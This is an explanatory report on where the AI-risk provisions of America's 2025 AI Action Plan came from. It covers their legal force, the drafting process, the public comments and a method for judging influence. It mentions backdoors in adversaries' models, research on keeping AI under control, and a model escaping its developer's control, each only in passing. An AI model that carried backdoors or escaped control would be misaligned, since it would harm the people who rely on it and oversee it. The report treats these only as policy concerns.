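# Where the AI safety provisions in America's 2025 AI Action Plan came from

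## The Action Plan and its provisions on AI risk

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", the Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence, on 23 July 2025. The 23-page plan describes a race for global dominance in AI, with China as the main rival, and most of its proposals would help American companies move faster through fewer rules, quicker permits for data centers and more exports. A smaller set deals with the harm that AI could do, or help people do. They would have federal agencies test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, tighten the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, fund research into how models work, and help AI companies guard against theft. These proposals need some explaining because the administration had begun its term by cancelling its predecessor's order on AI safety.

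### From Biden's order to Trump's

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds them without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. Joe Biden issued his main order on AI, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Among other things, it required AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government. The Trump administration called this rule overly burdensome, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

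Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. His letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms this. The revocation is easy to misattribute to the AI order Trump signed three days later, which also mentions revoking earlier policies.

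That later order, 14179, commissioned the Action Plan. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) sets a goal of sustaining American dominance in AI "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". It gave three presidential advisers 180 days to write a plan for reaching that goal. It also required them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind only what conflicted with the new policy.

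The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. Seven weeks later the Action Plan gave CAISI a part in most of the plan's work on risk.

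### Structure and legal force

The three officials who signed the plan held the three posts named in order 14179. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the drafting. David Sacks was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, signed in his second role as national security adviser.

The plan has three pillars, divided into 30 sections. Each section gives a paragraph or more of reasoning, followed by a list headed "Recommended Policy Actions". The lists contain 103 actions in total, one of which appears twice, word for word. "Accelerate AI Innovation" (15 sections, 58 actions) covers regulation, research, the workforce and the government's own use of AI. "Build American AI Infrastructure" (8 sections, 29 actions) covers data centers, the power grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. "Lead in International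 AI Diplomacy and Security" (7 sections, 16 actions) covers exports, export controls and national security risks. Many accounts give a rounder figure for the number of actions, such as the "more than 90" in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The word "recommended" fairly describes the plan's legal standing. Most of the actions begin with a command ("Evaluate", "Establish", "Publish"), and the paragraphs above them set out what the government "should" do. Latham & Watkins advised its clients that the plan is not formally binding and does not require any agency or company to take a specific step. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

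The plan also makes no law and provides no money, since new statutes and new spending need Congress. It contains no dollar figures and repeatedly refers agencies to programs and powers they already have. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter at OSTP, said in a June 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that the plan was meant to hold "just things the executive branch could do, not new laws". In *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of a September 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz refers to Kratsios's testimony that the executive branch can only go so far.

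Trump made some parts of the plan binding on the day of publication by signing three executive orders. One restricts federal purchases of language models that the administration considers ideologically biased, one speeds up permits for data centers, and one promotes exports of American AI. None deals with testing models for dangerous abilities, screening DNA orders or research on how models work, so agencies had only the plan's recommendations on those subjects.

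### The provisions on risk

The plan's introduction names three principles that cut across the pillars. The first two concern American workers and ideological bias. The third, which is the document's broadest statement about risk, is that the country must keep its technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors" and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The first half is about human adversaries, who might use a model to do damage or might steal it. The second half could also cover accidents, or a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, but the plan does not specify which risks this includes.

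A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could enable. The House Science Committee defines the plan's three research subjects: interpretability means understanding how AI systems work, control means keeping them under human control, and robustness means withstanding attacks by adversaries. Nucleic acid synthesis is the manufacture of custom DNA or RNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers. Screening means checking those orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger.

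On a fairly strict reading, ten of the plan's 30 sections deal mainly with harm from AI or with attacks on it. They hold 28 of the 103 actions, spread almost evenly over the pillars. These are the main ones, with the bodies that the White House text puts in charge:

| Subject | Wording in the plan | Lead | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | "Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks" | CAISI, with agencies expert in weapons and cyber risks | III |
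| Testing adversaries' models | "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior" | CAISI, with national security agencies | III |
| Evaluations ecosystem | "Support the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models" | NIST, Department of Energy, National Science Foundation | I |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | "Launch a technology development program" | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | I |
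| Biosecurity: screening of orders | "robust nucleic acid sequence screening and customer verification procedures" | None named | III |
| Biosecurity: data sharing among suppliers | "screen for potentially fraudulent or malicious customers" | OSTP | III |
| Security of AI companies | "actively protect AI innovations from security risks" | Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies | I |
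| Security of data centers | "Create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST with CAISI | II |
| Chip location checks | "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" | Commerce Department, OSTP, National Security Council | III |
| Threat sharing | "Establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director | II |
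| Assurance of intelligence systems | "publish an IC Standard on AI Assurance" ("IC" is the intelligence community) | Director of National Intelligence, with the Defense Department and CAISI | II |
| Incident response | "ensure AI is included in the establishment of standards, response frameworks" | NIST, including CAISI | II |

CAISI has a role in nine of the ten sections, all except the one on enforcing chip export controls. Curl, who sorted the whole plan by agency, lists 16 actions that involve CAISI. The White House was therefore relying heavily on a small center it had inherited and renamed, and gave it no new funds.

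The provisions differ in strength. Agencies are to "support" evaluation science, "explore" chip location features and "collaborate" with AI developers on security. They are to test frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", which presumes the companies' consent, whereas Biden's order had required the companies to report. Only the rule on DNA orders would put a duty on anyone outside government. It would "require" every institution with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders, with enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation", so an institution's own assurance would no longer be enough. The plan places no duty on AI developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents.

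The section on protecting AI companies lists "malicious cyber actors" and "insider threats" as dangers but includes nothing specific about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take from such a company, since whoever copies them has the model. The data center section is stricter. It requires facilities that run models on the government's most sensitive data to resist the most capable nation-states.

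### The language of security

The word "safety" occurs once in the plan, in "safety-critical". "Security" occurs more than 40 times outside the table of contents, and "cybersecurity" another six. Some of those occurrences are in the names of offices, such as the Department of Homeland Security, but the imbalance is still large.

The plan's reasons for each provision follow the same pattern. The interpretability section acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that their developers often cannot explain a given output. Safety researchers say much the same, but the plan concludes that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense or wherever else lives are at stake, and that understanding them better would let the country use AI more fully. The section on frontier models argues that because America leads in AI, dangers found in American models will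 probably soon appear in those of foreign adversaries. That argument supports testing without implying that American companies have built anything they should not have.

We cannot determine who proposed a provision from word counts and stated reasons. An official who had never met a safety advocate could have written these paragraphs, and so could an advocate who knew which arguments the administration would accept. But the paragraphs show how the White House was willing to present such measures.

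### Beside the deregulatory items

The plan's first section, "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", aims instead to reduce regulation. The White House budget office would lead a search across all agencies for rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", so that agencies could revise or repeal them. Agencies would also weigh a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they hand out AI-related funds, and limit the money where state rules might make it less effective. The section says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but does not define the term.

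Latham & Watkins saw the funding item as a revival of an idea that Congress had just dropped. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. The ban was later softened to a condition on federal funds, and the final bill contained neither. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's research center CSET, made the same comparison and noted that several large companies had asked for relief from a "patchwork" of state rules.

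The section also recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years to ensure they do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". State law and liability are two of the main ways for anyone other than a federal agency to hold a developer accountable for harm. The plan would narrow both while expanding what the federal government itself tests, studies and protects. These aims are compatible for someone who thinks national security officials should handle AI risk with willing companies, but much less so for anyone who thinks developers need outside rules.

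The plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Other actions in the plan put NIST at the center of the government's work on evaluations.

### How much of the plan the government has carried out

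The best-known estimate of overall progress comes from Ball. About 11 months after publication, he said that if one treats the plan as a to-do list, it was "probably 30% to 40% done", which he thought was good for a year. He added that some of the work had taken place in classified settings, so only someone with a security clearance could see all of it. Ball was giving his impression without an item-by-item count, and he had written much of the plan and had since left the White House. His estimate is also of little use for judging the provisions on risk, because the successes he named were in energy, grid connections, manufacturing and military use of AI.

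The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which counts the same 103 recommendations, reports that agencies responded with requests for information, model evaluations, new standards, grants and executive actions. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* reports that several recommendations had become working federal programs.

On security, by contrast, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient after major advances in AI's cyber abilities, but that the White House's response to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the document. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, after the debut of Anthropic's model Mythos. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order expands voluntary government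 oversight of advanced models without requiring licenses, and sets some tasks similar to those in Biden's Executive Order 14110. Ball saw senior officials reinventing ideas from the plan, including a larger role for CAISI, without consulting it.

### Four possible origins

Where did the provisions on risk come from, and how different would the plan have been without the involvement of safety advocates? Safety advocates here means groups and researchers whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, whatever their party or funder. There are four possible explanations, and more than one may apply to a single provision. The provisions may respond to public comments, since OSTP requested them in February and March 2025 and received more than 10,000, some from safety groups. Advocates may have influenced the plan less directly, by presenting safety measures over several years as protection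 against terrorists, thieves and rival states until officials came to hold that view themselves. Agencies and AI companies may already have been doing the work, in which case the plan only recorded existing practice. Or the provisions may reflect what Ball himself believed before he entered government. A close match between a comment and the final text is weak evidence of influence if an agency had started the same work a year earlier. Answering these questions therefore requires examining the dates and wording of each provision and what is known about how the White House put the plan together.

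## How the White House wrote the plan

Most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from Dean Ball, who did most of it. Ball had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, and wrote a weekly newsletter on AI policy called Hyperdimensional. He worked at OSTP for four months as senior policy advisor for AI and left in August 2025, a few weeks after the plan came out. Two long interviews from that period, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* and The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, give the fullest account.

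Both interviews rest on memory, and Ball gets some small details wrong. He told Statecraft that the order commissioning the plan also rescinded Biden's order on AI, and that Trump signed it in the first day or two. Trump actually signed two separate orders, three days apart. The interviews are probably more reliable on how the process worked than on exact dates.

### January to mid-April 2025

Order 14179 set a deadline of 22 July for the plan, and OSTP received the lead role within days of the order. OSTP is a weak office by White House standards. It controls no agency's budget and had 25 or 30 staff when Ball left. Former officials had told him that it had about 150 under Biden.

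OSTP published a request for information (RFI), a formal call for public comments, on 6 February, according to a client alert on Mondaq. It ran the RFI with NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, and accepted comments until 15 March. A week later, the law firm Mintz (2025) told clients it was not yet clear which proposals would be included in the plan, then due by mid-July.

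OSTP had no confirmed director while the comments came in, because Michael Kratsios was still waiting for the Senate to confirm him. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *USCC AI Action Plan 31425* (2025), a comment dated 14 March, opens with a greeting to "Acting Director Parker". Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Trump's first White House, was therefore running the office during the consultation, but it is unclear who, if anyone, was already writing policy. Ball says he did the drafting for the "vast majority" of the process, so somebody else may have started it.

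In August 2025, Ball looked back at notes he had made in February while drafting something "for the public RFI" and found them "pretty close" to the published plan. He was still outside the government in February, at Mercatus, so he was most likely drafting a comment of his own. If so, some of what looks like the influence of public comments may instead reflect views that the plan's future author already held.

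A week or two after the November 2024 election, Ball published a policy agenda for the new administration in his newsletter, and people who were about to join the administration got in touch. He talked with Kratsios before the inauguration. The offer came easily, Ball says, but the paperwork took months, because Congress sets OSTP's small budget and many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or nonprofits. The Foundation for American Innovation's staff biography, *Dean Ball*, lists a role as strategic advisor for AI at the National Science Foundation alongside the White House post, which would fit that arrangement. He started in mid-April.

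Kratsios therefore chose a drafter whose opinions on AI risk anyone could read.

### What Ball had proposed before taking office

In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in Hyperdimensional in November 2024, Ball argued that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He wrote that the Biden administration had mixed catastrophic risk with bias, misinformation, climate and many other issues, which made the subject partisan and left no room for technical priorities. He thought Republicans could hire good technical people and work with the leading AI companies if someone persuaded them that the risks deserved study. He called this an opportunity, not a prediction. He also asked whether the safety movement, which he saw as leaning left, could form "narrow and tactical alliances" with the new administration.

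That essay is a political argument. The list of measures is instead in the agenda that led to the job. thezvi's *AI #91*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, reproduces long passages of that agenda. In early 2025, while the administration was cutting recently hired federal staff, Ball defended the AI Safety Institute in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He wrote that the government should be able to test whether frontier models could help determined attackers cause catastrophes, that the institute already did this, and that its funding should increase.

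The table compares these proposals with the text of July 2025.

| Ball's proposal | Where | In the plan | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI builds tests for major risks with frontier companies | Agenda | CAISI tests frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers | Close |
| AISI lends expertise to agencies that test models with classified data | Agenda | CAISI works with agencies expert in weapons and cyber risks | Close |
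| AISI helps to start a wider, largely private evaluation ecosystem | Agenda, AISI essay | A section on building an evaluations ecosystem | Close |
| Serious scientific study of interpretability and alignment | Republican essay | A DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness | Close |
| Federal expertise on dangerous Chinese open models | AISI essay | CAISI looks for backdoors and malicious behavior in adversaries' models | Partial |
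| Standards for protecting training data and model weights | Agenda | Standards for high-security data centers, help for companies against theft, nothing specific on weights | Partial |
| A much narrower NIST risk framework | Agenda | NIST deletes references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change | Partial |
| Research on safeguards that users cannot strip out of open models | Agenda | Robustness research in general | Partial |
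| DARPA research on communication protocols for AI | Agenda | Nothing | None |
| A new order that keeps Biden's reporting rules for frontier labs | Agenda | No reporting duty | None |
| Voluntary guidelines for companies' safety policies | Agenda | Nothing | None |
| A law making frontier companies publish those policies | Agenda | Nothing | None |
| More money for AISI | AISI essay | No new funds | None |

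Most of the proposals that reached the plan were things an agency could do under existing powers with willing companies. Most of the others needed Congress to act or put a duty on developers. A proposal and the plan can also name the same agency but give it different work. Ball named DARPA in both his agenda and the plan, but he first wanted it to study something like the internet's basic protocols, and the plan assigns it interpretability.

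Some of the plan's provisions on risk have no counterpart in the known writings: the screening of synthetic DNA orders, the center for sharing threat information, the rules on incident response and the location checks on chips. Ball later gave a reason for acting early on some of these subjects. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that government should usually react to problems rather than anticipate them, except when threats are clearly defined. His example was quantum computers, which experts have good reason to believe will break today's encryption, and he put biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class. This explains why he would welcome such measures, but not who brought them to him.

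Ball is not a safety advocate. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on frontier developers, and he thinks the odds of a model turning on humanity are low, though not zero. But he takes misuse seriously, and he raised the prospect of new pathogens designed with AI in his first article on AI, in October 2023.

Ball's agreement with safety advocates also predates the plan. Mowshowitz, who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he agreed with most of Ball's agenda. He objected mainly to Ball's wish to wait before giving anyone power to act on catastrophic risks. In a comment under the agenda on Hyperdimensional, a self-described AI safety researcher called it the best take on AI regulation they had seen.

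Ball's views had been changing too. He came to support SB 53, California's milder successor to SB 1047. He told 80,000 Hours that his reasons included OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that convinced him capabilities would rise quickly, and a growing "mutual understanding" with the people behind SB 1047. He was talking about state bills, not the federal plan. Still, safety advocates had some part in forming Ball's opinions, so they may have indirectly influenced any provision that came from him.

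### Drafting and clearance

By late April, two or three weeks into the job, Ball had a draft that he estimates was between two thirds and 75% of the way to its final form. He told Statecraft that most of the research for the plan was done before he joined. He advises anyone taking a policy job in government to arrive with ideas worked out, because there is no time to think once inside.

Clearance, in which agencies approve text that concerns them, took the next two and a half months. Normally the White House calls together every agency with a stake in a policy, and they shape the document together over several drafts. The three executive orders that accompanied the plan went through this joint process. Because the plan itself is not binding, Ball had, in his words, "a lot of latitude" to choose another method.

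Ball sent each section's reasoning and list of actions separately to the agencies named in it and to any others he thought had a stake. An agency named in only one action still received the section's whole list. The Commerce Department, which appears almost everywhere, saw nearly the whole plan. Ball compares the process to 20 or perhaps 40 separate reviews running in parallel. White House offices received the complete text about a month before publication. Agencies saw all of it only at the very end, and he asked them to approve only their own parts.

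He says that having fewer readers meant fewer leaks, since officials often leak a draft to kill an idea they dislike. He also wanted to avoid comments from career staff on subjects outside their work, and thought that a full review would have "squashed" some good ideas. When two agencies wanted incompatible changes, whoever was drafting the text decided.

Ball also rehearsed the arguments with AI. Staff cannot use language models on White House computers and may not give them draft documents, so he described a proposal in general terms and had a model play, for example, a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission objecting to it. This let him prepare for the first round of objections before he met the officials. He says that no AI wrote or saw any of the plan's text before its release.

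He credits the real officials with greatly improving the plan. He said the April text was a blurry image that agencies' comments brought into focus, and in a post on the day the White House published the plan, he wrote that it would be "far weaker" without them. The April draft is not public, so outsiders can't easily tell which provisions changed or whether an agency added any.

Late in May, Marco Rubio reorganized the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that usually leads on security policy and has far more staff than OSTP. Many technology policies that the NSC had shared responsibility for passed to OSTP by default, and anything "vaguely AI-related" passed to Ball. This strengthened OSTP inside the White House. Ball thinks it also weakened OSTP in its dealings with the departments, because even a cabinet secretary struggles to resist the White House when the NSC is involved.

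The reorganization came too late to explain why the plan has provisions on risk, since the text was mostly settled a month earlier. It may help explain why they remained, because a stronger NSC staff could have rewritten the sections on frontier models and biosecurity to suit itself, or made them stricter. Rubio still had to sign the plan.

Outsiders gave their views in meetings as well as in public comments. Ball says he met hundreds of people from outside government, possibly more than a thousand, before the plan came out. AI companies briefed him, and what they told him in private was sometimes "a very important part" of his decisions. The Paperwork Reduction Act limited these consultations, because an official who asks more than nine members of the public the same question must follow a formal procedure. The comments are on a government website, but most of these conversations have no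 public record.

### Tests for tracing a provision

Six questions help to establish where a provision came from. The first is whether the government was already doing what the provision calls for. AISI had agreements with frontier labs to test models before release, so a plan telling its successor to test models needed no outside prompting. But the Trump administration was cancelling much of what Biden had started, and a program could easily disappear. Almost all of AISI's staff were in their probationary period in January 2025, when a memo from the White House personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing such employees. Ball called this an existential threat to the institute. When a measure continued from the Biden years, it also helps to ask who defended it.

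A shared topic is almost no evidence that a provision came from a particular proposal, since hundreds of organizations had written about evaluations by 2025. A shared phrase is better evidence if it is unusual, and so is an odd pairing of agencies or a copied mistake. Missing phrases prove little in this case, because Ball sometimes chose dull language on purpose and could have reworded an advocate's idea the same way. He told The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 that the plan refers obliquely to the military taking over the country's data centers in a crisis, in language bland enough that few people noticed. He was writing partly for officials who would reread the document later, once they took AI more seriously.

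Dates can rule out some explanations of where a provision came from. A proposal in Ball's November 2024 agenda did not come from a March 2025 comment. By June, the main draft was two months old, so a report published that month could have affected the text only through an agency or a White House office. If the comments affected the text, they most likely did so in the few weeks between 15 March and late April. That was long enough for a good suggestion to get in, but not for Ball to have built the plan from the comments.

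How much one group's support mattered also depends on how many others asked for the same thing. If AI companies, the Pentagon and three think tanks all wanted a measure, losing one of them would probably have changed little. Ball deliberately looked for such measures. He describes the plan as many separate ventures, and advises people in his position to find proposals that get different groups "rowing in the same direction". Most of the provisions that survived probably had several sponsors.

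The people who could have stopped a measure included Ball, the agencies that cleared each section, the White House offices that saw the whole text, and the three officials who signed it. Ball says that a staffer who follows personal judgment over the president's wishes "will not get far", so he would have dropped some ideas before anyone else saw them. Advocates may have helped most by making a measure respectable enough that nobody objected, but that kind of influence is the hardest to document.

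Insiders' accounts need the same care as other evidence. On publication day Ball called the public comments "essential". Weeks later, after leaving government, he told Statecraft that many were very helpful but that most of the benefit came from a small number, and he gave data center power as an example. The second statement is more specific, and he no longer spoke for the government when he made it. Among his regrets in that interview was not having time to finish work on hospitals and the Veterans Affairs health system. He also thought the plan had too little on AI governance. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy. OpenAI is one of the companies whose models the plan asks the government to test, so he has had a stake in how officials interpret the plan since then.

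A close match between an organization's comment and the final text is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. With 10,000 comments on file, almost any sentence in the plan will resemble something in one of them. Both texts may also draw on the same older source, such as an AISI document or a widely read think-tank report. And skilled lobbyists work out what an administration is likely to do and then ask for it, so their comments can closely match the plan without having influenced it.

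The second is an organization's own claim of success. Groups that depend on donors have reason to announce their victories and no reason to publish the recommendations that officials ignored. Their claims also usually rest on the matching text, so they add little to it. Officials can easily thank a group that had little influence, and their silence may mean only that crediting safety groups was unwise in this administration.

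### A worked example

An actor's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that actor. As an invented example, suppose a provision had a 70% chance of appearing in the plan if no safety advocates were involved, and an 85% chance if they were. The advocates' counterfactual influence would be 15 percentage points.

It may help to imagine 100 versions of 2025. In 70 of them the provision appears whether or not advocates take part. In 15 it appears only because they did, and in the other 15 it never appears. The real plan contains the provision, so the real 2025 is one of the 85 versions where it did, and in 15 of those 85, about 18%, the advocates made the difference. (This assumes that their support never put officials off, which is not certain in an administration that distrusted the word "safety".)

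Even if an advocacy group's comment matched the provision word for word, the group would still have added 15 points to the provision's chance of appearing, because the match doesn't change the 70% chance that the White House would have acted anyway. A second invented provision resembles advocates' comments only loosely, but it had a 10% chance of appearing without them and a 30% chance with them. They added 20 points to its chance, and if it appears, there is a two-thirds chance that it does so because of them.

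The starting figure depends on what "without advocates" means. If it means only that they sent no comments in 2025, 70% may be fair for the first provision. If it also means they hadn't spent years persuading officials that governments should test AI models, the plan might have had no AISI to build on. In that case, the starting figure might be 50%, and the advocates' contribution 35 points.

Advocates can also change how strong a provision is. A measure that was certain to appear as a suggestion might appear as a requirement because somebody argued for it. In that case, the advocates' influence depends on how likely the requirement was with and without them.

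## What the public comments asked for

Of the ways outsiders could have influenced the Action Plan, the public comments are the easiest to study because OSTP put them online. When the White House announced their release on 24 April 2025, Michael Kratsios said their "huge volume" reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. NITRD lists 10,068 responses, after removing duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. Some reports give lower figures because they predate the release, such as the 8,755 that Mintz gave in March.

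Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025) lists Paul McCartney, New York governor Kathy Hochul and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman among those who wrote or co-signed a comment. Most of the others were private citizens.

### Individuals and organizations

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on science and technology policy, published a searchable database of the comments five days after their release. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions, or 93%. About 40% of these individuals gave no name or an obvious pseudonym. Over 90% of the individual submissions were extremely short, hostile and without a policy proposal, and around 95% were about AI and copyright.

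In *The People Have Spoken*, Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) interpreted the comments from individuals in much the same way. They set aside 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" They found that another 463 had little detail but a strong message. Many of these commenters said that training AI on creative work was theft, and some wanted further development to stop.

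The plan does not mention copyright, the subject of roughly 88% of the public comments OSTP received, although Trump spoke about it when he announced the plan. The number of requests therefore did not decide the plan's contents.

To find usable proposals, IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organizations. It grouped them into 20 topics, and a recommendation could belong to more than one. Infrastructure had 1,129 recommendations, security had 721 (apparently by coincidence, the same as the number of submissions), "evidence of risks" had 605, and export controls had 194.

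The recommendations on security and risk included most of the measures that later appeared in the plan. Organizations wanted standard tests for dangerous abilities, research on interpretability, a system for reporting incidents, chips that reveal their location, and better protection of model weights. Some also wanted mandatory tests by outside auditors. IFP's summary does not mention screening of DNA orders, but it covers only the topics closest to the institute's interests.

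IFP also submitted its own proposals in the comments, and it had contact with the plan's author. In his interview with Statecraft, whose host works at IFP, Ball explained why he disliked part of IFP's proposal for data centers on federal land. IFP had a stake in which ideas it highlighted, though this is no reason to doubt the counts. The database appeared when Ball's draft was already well advanced, so it could have helped during clearance but probably not in the first weeks of writing.

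### Comparing the comments with the plan

IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, compared the plan with 755 comments from organizations and academics, the number left after subtracting IFP's 9,313 individuals. IAPP found that the plan matched common requests on AI education, data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and business. The White House followed its own priorities on "woke AI", which few organizations had raised. It also went further than commenters had asked on chip manufacturing, export controls and the Pentagon's use of AI.

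The plan omitted three common requests: copyright guidance, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. IAPP described the provisions on evaluating systems and understanding how they work as "slight nods" toward the guardrails. On this reading, the plan's safety provisions are a small part of what many organizations wanted, and the part that burdens companies least.

There is little academic work on this question. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the comments with the plan using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It concludes that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and that individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives are less visible. Topic modelling can show that two texts discuss the same subject,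 but it can't easily show whether they take the same position or whether one influenced the other.

In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Georgetown University student Rishi Dinesh matched company comments to passages of the plan and argued that the similarities "should not be attributed to coincidence". His main reason is that the Administrative Procedure Act obliges agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies when agencies make binding rules, and the plan is a set of recommendations.

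Some of Dinesh's matches are still good evidence. Meta asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, an unusually specific idea, and the plan tells agencies to explore one. His case on open-source AI is weaker. He credits Meta, saying no other top AI company discussed the subject. But Carvão and colleagues quote OpenAI's comment on it, and several think tanks also supported open models. Dinesh himself points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser export controls in some respect, while the plan calls for stricter enforcement.

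Governments often leave no record of what they did with comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The American case was a Commerce Department agency's consultation on open models under Biden, and the agency's report did not show how comments had influenced it. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's summary of the study, policymakers in the three countries did not appear responsive to the few people who took part. OSTP's silence about individual comments was therefore normal, and is little evidence of whether anyone read them.

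### What companies and safety groups wanted

In spring 2025, Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, and the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, each summarized what the better-known organizations wrote about safety. The American Action Forum's summary is titled *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The table combines both summaries with the Harvard study and Dinesh's paper. A dash means that none of the four sources reports a position, though the organization may have had one.

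| Organization | Testing of AI models | AI Safety Institute | Incidents and emergencies | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rapid federal tests of powerful models, foreign and domestic | Keep it and give it legal authority | – | Mandatory tests if evidence shows critical security risks |
| OpenAI | Voluntary partnership through the Commerce Department | Perhaps "reimagining" it | – | Opposes state rules for frontier models |
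| Google | Joint work by labs and intelligence agencies | – | – | Opposes disclosures that reveal trade secrets, and state rules |
| Amazon | Federal support for evaluation science | – | – | Opposes a patchwork of state laws |
| Palantir | Investment in tests before deployment | – | – | – |
| Center for Data Innovation | – | Keep it but refocus it | National incident database | – |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Joint work by labs and intelligence agencies | – | National incident database | Rules that prevent disasters without stopping innovation |
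| CSET | Joint work by labs and intelligence agencies | – | National incident database | Whistleblower protection at frontier companies |
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | – | – | Simulations of AI-driven emergencies | Mandatory outside audits |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Assessment of accuracy and fairness | – | – | – |

CAIP, an advocacy group that campaigned for federal regulation of frontier AI, is the clearest safety advocate in the table. Anthropic is harder to classify because it sells frontier models, which would have to undergo the tests it recommends. But its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Carvão and colleagues call it the notable exception in an industry where advocacy for safety is "largely absent". CNAS is a defense think tank, and the Center for Data Innovation usually opposes new technology regulation.

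OpenAI's comment treated testing as part of a bargain. It proposed that companies could work voluntarily with the government through a single "front door", which would coordinate expertise on security and the economy. In return, the federal government would override state rules on the security of frontier models. Dinesh notes that OpenAI named California's SB 1047 as an example of what it wanted to avoid. Google also wanted federal law to override state law, and argued that developers should not be liable for every use of their models when they cannot see or control it.

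Companies and think tanks with little else in common supported some form of testing. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir all proposed it, so OSTP would have received the idea even if every safety group had stayed silent. Support for new duties was much narrower. The plan calls for tests "in partnership" with developers, which is closer to what OpenAI wanted than to what Anthropic or CAIP wanted.

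### Safety as national security

National-security framing means arguing for a safety measure by saying it protects the country from adversaries, terrorists or theft. Suppose the government tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. An advocate can defend the same test by arguing either that companies in a hurry release dangerous products or that terrorists will use whatever they can get. The first argument implies that companies need supervision, while the second implies that they are potential partners against a common enemy.

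This framing suits biological weapons, cyberattacks, stolen models and hidden flaws in Chinese systems. It is less useful for discrimination or lost jobs, which don't involve a foreign enemy. A model that escapes its developer's control is a borderline case, because an advocate can describe it as a hazard to the military even though it can happen without an attack.

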